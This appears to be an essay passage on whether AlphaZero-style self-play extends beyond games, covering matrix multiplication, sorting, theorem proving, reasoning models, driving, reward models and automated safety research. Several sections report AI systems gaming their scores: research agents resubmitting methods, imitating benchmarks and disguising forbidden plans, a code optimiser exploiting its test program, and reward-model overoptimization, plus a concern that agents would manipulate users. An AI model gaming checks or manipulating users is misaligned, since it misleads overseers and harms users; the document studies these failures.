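Engines usually recommend the move that is best if both sides continue perfectly, which may not be the best advice for a person. Suppose a sharp move gives a 60% chance of winning with perfect play afterwards but 45% with the player's usual follow-up, while a simpler move gives 55% and 50%. The simpler move is better for this player. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) develops advice of this kind, which worked in simulations, and describes an experiment to test it with 20 club players. The experiment concerns help during a game, which could benefit players without teaching them anything. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that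 the lines engines recommend are often too complicated for most players to follow.

Explanations in words might help people use more of what engines find. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, built a system that describes an engine's strategy in ordinary language, then tested the descriptions on people and on language models. They found words a promising way to pass on a strategy, but descriptions made only of chess concepts had limits. A description also has to be useful when the opponent departs from the expected line. "Attack on the queenside", for example, gives a player little help in answering a surprising reply. They also found that language models were not a reliable substitute for human players in judging the descriptions.

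A fair test also has to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess experiment designed to do this. Some learners see only the engine's recommended moves, some also get a placebo explanation with no useful content, and others get the moves with an explanation they can act on. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the lessons cover forks and pins, which are beginner tactics. The same design could test explanations of AlphaZero's less familiar ideas.

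*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) notes that researchers have paid far more attention to how programs learn strategies than to whether players can understand them. All the experiments above used chess. Go professionals might have gained more from a similar experiment in 2017, when superhuman engines were still new to them.

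## Trials outside games where results can be checked automatically

AlphaZero's method needs a fast simulator and a score that can be computed without human judgment. Searching for computer algorithms and proving theorems meet both conditions. Language models and driving programs meet them only partly, so their developers have had to rely on human data or simplified simulators.

### Matrix multiplication as a single-player game

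A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices using eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications and some extra additions. His method also works on blocks inside larger matrices, so multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a game for AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero. The game starts with a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones, S, which records the products that belong in each entry of the answer. A move consists of three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, and stands for one multiplication. The algorithm adds up entries of the first matrix with weights u and entries of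 the second with weights v, multiplies the two sums, and adds the result to the answer with weights w. The simulator then subtracts the move's contribution from the grid:

S ← S − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the grid of all products formed by taking one number from each of the lists u, v and w. Once the game's grid contains only zeros, the moves form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. An incorrect algorithm can't reach all zeros. Each move loses a point, so shorter algorithms score higher.

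AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, it found an algorithm that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Sun and Li (2024) at Fudan University reproduced the system in *OpenTensor* and also found efficient algorithms.

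AlphaTensor learned partly by imitation, but from computer-generated solutions rather than algorithms that people had devised. Finding a short list of moves for a given grid is very hard, but building a grid from a list of moves is easy. Fawzi and colleagues chose moves at random and added up their contributions, which gave them 5 million grids with known solutions. Training on both these solutions and the program's own games worked much better than training on either alone. The developers still supplied the game, a network suited to such grids, and the permitted coefficients, such as whole numbers from −2 to 2. Limiting the coefficients may exclude some better algorithms.

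### AlphaDev and sorting

DeepMind used a similar game to look for faster ways to sort short lists, which larger sorting programs do constantly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which builds a program one processor instruction at a time. A simulator runs the unfinished program on test lists and compares the output with the correct order. AlphaDev earns one reward for correctness and another for a short or fast program.

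| Task | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, best human program |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

One of AlphaDev's savings removes an instruction from the standard program for sorting three numbers. Part of that program finds the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version compares only A and B.

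For lists of varying length, a program with fewer instructions isn't always faster. When AlphaDev trained on measured speed rather than instruction count, its programs took about 4% to 6% less time than those written by humans. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers. These made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

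AlphaDev started without any known sorting program, but its developers removed illegal and pointless instructions from its choices. They compared it with a simpler search that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. This search failed to find the best programs for lists of fixed length when it started from nothing, but it matched AlphaDev on those lists with less computation when it started from a nearly optimal human program. For lists of varying length, it stayed close to the human program and missed faster ones that AlphaDev found.

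This experiment directly compared starting from human solutions with starting from nothing, a comparison DeepMind never published for Go. Starting from human solutions saved a great deal of work on the simpler tasks, but on the harder ones it seems to have kept the search near existing solutions. The result may not apply to programs that learn, because Mankowitz and colleagues didn't give AlphaDev the same starting point.

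### AlphaProof

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero, which uses Lean as both simulator and proof checker. At each step AlphaProof receives the current assumptions and the goals still to prove, then writes a short command called a tactic. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it. AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into parts, all of them need proofs, so the tree search gives priority to the part with the highest estimated difficulty.

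Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a program that learns mathematics needs many different problems. Hubert and colleagues took about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language and used a language model to translate them into around 80 million Lean statements for training AlphaProof. The translations were often wrong. Shortly before AlphaProof's first competition, the translator correctly translated only 60% of 50 typical olympiad problems on the first try. However, a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving it.

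AlphaProof used human work in other ways too. Its network first learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Lean's public library. These steps still made up 10% of the training examples during reinforcement learning. AlphaProof had no human proofs for the million problems themselves and learned from the proofs it found. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days over the whole project, while reinforcement learning took 80,000 and imitating the human proofs took about 10.

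Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
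| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the extra training, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then trained on these while it continued to attempt the original problem.

Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but it needed two or three days for each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. Gold required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached (Google DeepMind, 2024).

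AlphaProof used human data more like the original AlphaGo than AlphaZero. It began by imitating people, then went well beyond that level during reinforcement learning, as its success rate on new problems rose steadily. Lean made this possible by checking without error whether each proof was valid, but people still had to supply the problems.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers usually then train it to imitate good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that step for a model called R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model. This required no simulator because the model only had to write text. R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and it received rewards for correct answers and for using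 the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran computer code on test cases.

Checking only the final answer is weaker than checking a whole proof in Lean, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. DeepSeek left out problems that asked for a proof because it had no reliable way to mark them.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared them with each other. An answer with reward r received the weight

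A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question teaches the model nothing.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. Its answers also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this during reinforcement learning.

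R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek prepared a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero produced the original reasoning, people rewrote some of it in a more conversational style, another model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. R1 first learned to imitate these examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, more imitation (including ordinary writing), and a final stage that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

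| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating the examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Answers preferred by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

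Imitation made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered most of the loss, although R1-Zero still scored higher in science and on the Chinese olympiad. The table can't show how much the readable examples contributed to R1, because R1 also had more training and more kinds of data. In a separate test, rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, which DeepSeek accepted because readers preferred the result.

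### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero had no human reasoning to imitate in this training, but it still needed questions with known answers. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 from programming contests. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own problems instead, starting from one program that returns its input.

Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. Suppose the program squares a number and adds one, so that 3 gives 10. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the 3, or find an input that gives 10. In the second case, both 3 and −3 would be correct, because the check runs the program on the model's answer. The model might also have to write the program from some examples of inputs and outputs, and the check then tests that program on other examples.

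The same model earns a reward for setting good problems. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, so a problem the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This reward has to keep the problems at the right difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in Go.

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others that had trained on collected problems. The table groups them by base model:

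| Base model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 collected mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own problems | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Its own problems | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

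Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat every model of this size trained on collected problems, by at least 1.8 points on average, but that comparison involves two different base models. When both started from the general model, the one trained on collected problems did better. A single AIME question also changes the overall average by about 0.3 points, so gaps of one or two points don't mean much. The gains in mathematics, of 10.9 and 15.2 points, are more impressive because all the problems the model wrote for itself were about code.

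*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training in later systems often stalls or collapses after early gains. A model may set problems that look different but require the same reasoning, or return to problems like those from earlier rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites other research that attributes the stall to models earning the reward for setting problems without setting useful ones. Self-play in Go can also cycle, but a Go program can't raise its score by changing the rules.

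Some newer systems give the model better practice material. *SPADE* (2026) trains the model in artificial environments that run as code, and describes another system, PasoDoble, that bases its problems on a collection of pretraining text. PasoDoble kept improving past the point where the earlier R-Zero levelled off. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) is designed for long tasks whose reward can be split into parts and checked, while *G-Zero* (2026) uses no outside check.

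### What "zero" leaves in

AlphaZero started with random weights, but R1-Zero and the Absolute Zero models started with networks already trained on human text. DeepSeek's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and books, including much mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this material had exposed the base model to many examples of reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

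Unlike a Go network, a language model with random weights could hardly have started learning from its own attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular ten-token sequence about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. "Zero" in the names of these language models therefore means that a later stage of training used either no human reasoning or no human problems.

Reinforcement learning may give a model new abilities, or it may make the model use existing ones more reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* leans towards the second view, describing the training as unlocking potential that the base model already had. The Absolute Zero results fit this view, since better base models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 3.2.

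A more direct test is to give both models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80%, the improvement is very useful, but the base model could already solve the problem.

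In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this test on several models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Training had apparently made the models concentrate on approaches that usually worked and drop some that worked occasionally. Later that year, an Nvidia team trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. Most of the gain from ordinary training therefore probably comes from abilities the base model already has, but longer training can add new ones.

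### Driving

A driving simulator can automatically detect when a car crashes, leaves the road or reaches its destination. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play takes billions of steps to reach human level, far more than anyone could collect safely on real roads.

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple introduced in 2025. One network controlled all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and learned entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. People designed the rewards and supplied the maps, but the network saw no examples of human driving. It set records on three driving benchmarks, including tests in recorded real traffic. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it crashed or left the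 road.

In that last test, the other road users were copies of the same network. DORA also played Diplomacy well with copies of itself, but did badly with human-like players. Recorded traffic is a better test, but cars that only replay their recorded movements can't react to an unexpected manoeuvre. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting programs did not drive as well as Gigaflow's and differed from human drivers in several ways. Because the researchers had made major changes to the training, their result is only weak evidence of whether Gigaflow's own figures could be reproduced.

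*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human driving one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a program that only maximises its reward may be unpredictable to the people around it. An earlier method, Human-Regularized PPO, used a small amount of recorded driving to keep the program close to human behaviour, much as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. *SPACeR* instead trains a large model on human driving and rewards the self-play program for actions to which this model assigns a high probability. The resulting programs were competitive with the best programs trained by imitation.

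*TerraZero* (2026) objects that staying close to recorded driving prevents self-play from exploring freely, and that a separate model of human drivers takes extra resources. Some loss of freedom is probably worth accepting on a road, where a manoeuvre is often dangerous because other people don't expect it. The same loss would be a decisive objection in Go, where an unfamiliar move can be better. *SHRED* (2026) tries to prepare a program for varied traffic without human recordings by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving, goals and rewards. This may make the program more adaptable, but it can't teach local habits that don't follow from the rewards.

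*Pictura* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's driving network receives exact information from the simulator that a car's sensors can hardly provide. Realistic images would make the simulator too slow for self-play, so *Pictura* draws only the outlines of lanes and road users from the driver's point of view. *SHRED* mentions another approach, TerraTransfer, which connects a driving program trained by self-play to an already trained vision network, so the program does not have to learn vision from scratch.

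## Evidence from work with no automatic check

A driving simulator can detect a crash, but no program can directly measure whether a letter is tactful, a burger tastes right or a research project is worth a year's work. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, developers need a substitute for an automatic score, and the usual substitutes all rely on human judgment at some point.

### Preferences, written criteria and models as judges

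The most common substitute is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to people's choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty, like the one in Diplodocus, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Choosing between two poems takes less skill than writing one, so a model can learn to write better than the people who rate it, but it learns nothing from qualities the raters don't notice.

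OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, after training it to imitate answers written by contractors. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Another substitute is a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for marking answers in 5,000 health conversations. Suppose a rubric gives five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and three for asking about medicines, and takes away four for a wrong dose. An answer that does all three scores four out of eight. Once experts have written the criteria, a language model can use them to mark any number of answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly uses expert-written guidance to score long scientific answers. HealthBench and AISI's tasks are tests, but developers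 can also use rubric scores as rewards in training.

Developers can also ask a language model which of two answers is better, giving it only general instructions. This is the cheapest method, but the model's judgments are biased, for example toward whichever answer appears first.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

When a network supplies the score, training also rewards the network's mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices to produce imperfect copies of it. They then had a language model write n answers to each request and kept the one that a copy scored highest.

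As n grew, the copy's score kept rising. The true judge's score rose more slowly and, with the weaker copies, eventually fell. The true improvement fitted the formula

improvement = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the copy. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the improvement peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and disappears when d reaches 10. Larger copies that had learned from more comparisons held up for longer. Go has no such peak when the reward is the result of the game, because winning is the goal itself.

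The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects a similar problem in a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes it as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression from using the model and reading other users' reactions, so it can't establish what in the training was responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say when announcing the model that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with.

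### Agents against 28 researchers

Two studies from August 2026, both involving Anthropic, tested how well AI can do safety research. The AI did very well in one and poorly in the other, and the main difference was whether it could find out if an idea worked.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small language models. The faults, which public benchmarks already measured, included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours, and five agents working on the same fault shared their results.

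The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, whose scores were combined by a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

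For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

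The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. More attempts make a high score by luck more likely. If only noise separated the scores, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about one. Noise doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the leading methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. But the agents' advantage over people may have come mostly from being able to test their ideas.

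Results were also similar whether agents started from a researcher's idea or chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each. But both groups had read the same human research. Removing that reading lowered the result for sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, based on one run with the reading and one without.

Chen and colleagues found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Training against a single benchmark failed to produce a general improvement even without cheating, so the agents had to improve on several at once.

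In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in simulated audits for the ten faults, and the released model scored 72%. The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, while Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. These figures exaggerate the reduction in data, because Sonnet worked only on the ten faults in the audit and the early version had already received some alignment training.

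### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested an earlier step in research, deciding which project to pursue. Ten safety researchers scored, from 1 to 5, 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

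The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it in 77%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all of them were close enough to 50% that their picks might have been random.

Before the discussions, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgments after discussion, and higher still when small score differences were excluded. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of the test's researchers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another commenter calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought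 neither side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

The models struggled partly because they often judged how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for. The instructions, which were the same for the researchers and the models, said not to do this. Fable 5 chose the experts' favourite in 69% of the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it did so in only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

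Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. Still, doing well on those general tests didn't guarantee a good score on this one.

A low score on TASTE doesn't prove poor judgment, because the test measures agreement with experts and nobody carried out the proposals. AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals less often than a network trained on human games did, but in Go a match could settle which was better. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the experts' disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% came from weighing importance,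 novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can decide how much each should count.

### When experiments decide who was right

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured research judgment by its results. A model received one of eight fixed problems in AI research, designed experiments, and drew conclusions from them, while a separate program wrote all the code. Sherburn compared how much computation the model and human experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much as the best expert attempt, a multiplier of 2.3. The margin of error on the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end the model needed less computation than the expert.

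AI matched or beat experts at choosing experiments when it received a score after each one, but did badly at choosing projects when the choices were judged only by other experts' opinions. However, TasteVal supplied the problems, so it did not test whether a model would pick a good problem.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested how language models choose research problems. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. As with TASTE, a higher score means closer resemblance to people, so a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

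Ordinary office work also mixes measurable results with judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six, including the two top models on Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Failures are also harder to notice without a reliable check like the result of a Go game. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that both people and agents miss. Researchers would then believe a system was safe when it wasn't.

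### What developers bought from experts

Companies that recruit experts for AI developers were large businesses by 2025. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had made more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and Scale AI had made $870 million. Mercor, a newer competitor, said in October that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour.

The work had become more varied. InstructGPT's contractors had written sample answers and ranked the model's answers. By 2025 developers also wanted rubrics like HealthBench's, tests based on real jobs, and practice environments. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or an accounting program where an agent attempts a task and receives a score. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

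AI developers still use human demonstrations. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for training its systems.

The examples from 2026 are smaller. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist data companies to make 206 tasks for a test called GDPx, in fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour for ideas, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour. Baig and colleagues paid their researchers for judgments.

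This evidence is consistent with a shift from demonstrations towards tests, criteria and environments, but it doesn't measure one. None of the reports breaks down a developer's spending by type of work. The recruiters' revenue covers every kind of task, and Anthropic's billion was a plan under discussion. The large totals date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't use them to tell what changed in 2026. The categories also overlap, since an expert who builds an environment may also write a sample solution for it.

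### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton, who wrote the "bitter lesson" essay, expect human data to become much less important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that developers had already used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would. Such data also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions has neither limit, and its data improve as the agent improves, as in self-play. Silver and Sutton pointed to AlphaProof as an early example.

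For work without a formal check, they proposed basing rewards on measured consequences instead of raters' opinions. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. People could still give feedback on results. In one example, a user reports whether a cake was tasty, which is better evidence than a rater's opinion of a recipe nobody has baked. A second network would learn how to combine the signals and would adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied.

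Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this plan leaves the hardest problem unsolved. An agent rewarded for its user's satisfaction can also earn more reward by manipulating the user, and a more capable agent would be better at it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the credit assignment problem in October 2025. When a long task yields a single result, reinforcement learning also rewards the mistakes in a successful attempt. A Go program can make up for this by playing millions of games, but many real tasks are too slow for that.

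Silver and Sutton acknowledged that the need for real-world testing limits how fast an AI can improve. A new drug, for example, still needs trials in people, which take time regardless of computing power. They counted this as a possible safety benefit, because the delay might give people enough time to react.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study fit Silver and Sutton's prediction well. They learned more from their own trials than from experts' ideas, and 74% of their methods trained the small model on its own output rather than a stronger model's. TasteVal also supports the prediction. But people had built the benchmarks in both studies, and the agents had already learned from human text, as R1-Zero had. The evidence therefore supports learning from experience as a later stage of training better than it supports training without human data.

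The evidence also partly supports the objections. The cheating agents are a mild case of what Byrnes fears, and they exploited the score even though Chen and colleagues had designed it to prevent cheating. TASTE is a harder case for Silver and Sutton because, although running both proposals in a pair would produce outcomes to measure, it could take months, and people would still have to decide which outcome mattered more.

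### A software engineer and a food developer

Comparing an engineer who makes existing software run faster with a developer of plant-based meat shows how much depends on the kind of work.

| What self-play relied on in Go | Speeding up software | Developing plant-based meat |
|---|---|---|
| A fast, exact simulator | Run the program, often in seconds | Mix, cook and eat each recipe |
| An automatic check | Compare the output and measure the time | Tasters' ratings, which differ from person to person |
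| Early successes within reach | Start from a program that works | Start from an existing product |
| No need to know particular people's habits | Mostly true, though colleagues must maintain the code | False, because the aim is to please particular customers |

Software suits AlphaZero's approach well, as AlphaDev's sorting routines show, but the automatic check has to be sound. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made code for graphics processors 10 to 100 times faster, then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the program that tested its results. An engineer can fix a flaw like that and run the search again. People still have to decide which programs matter and how much complexity to accept for a gain in speed.

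There is no automatic way to measure how good plant-based meat tastes. The closest thing to a simulator would be a network that predicts how people will rate a recipe. In December 2026 the Food Intelligence Lab published TasteBench, a test of such predictions built on more than 21,000 human taste evaluations. AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced that many game results in about 19 minutes. An agent that searched for recipes with the highest predicted rating would also find ones the network overrates, just as Gao and colleagues' language model found overrated answers. Tasters would have to try the most promising recipes and correct the network with their ratings, and a company selling the same product in another country might need new tasters.
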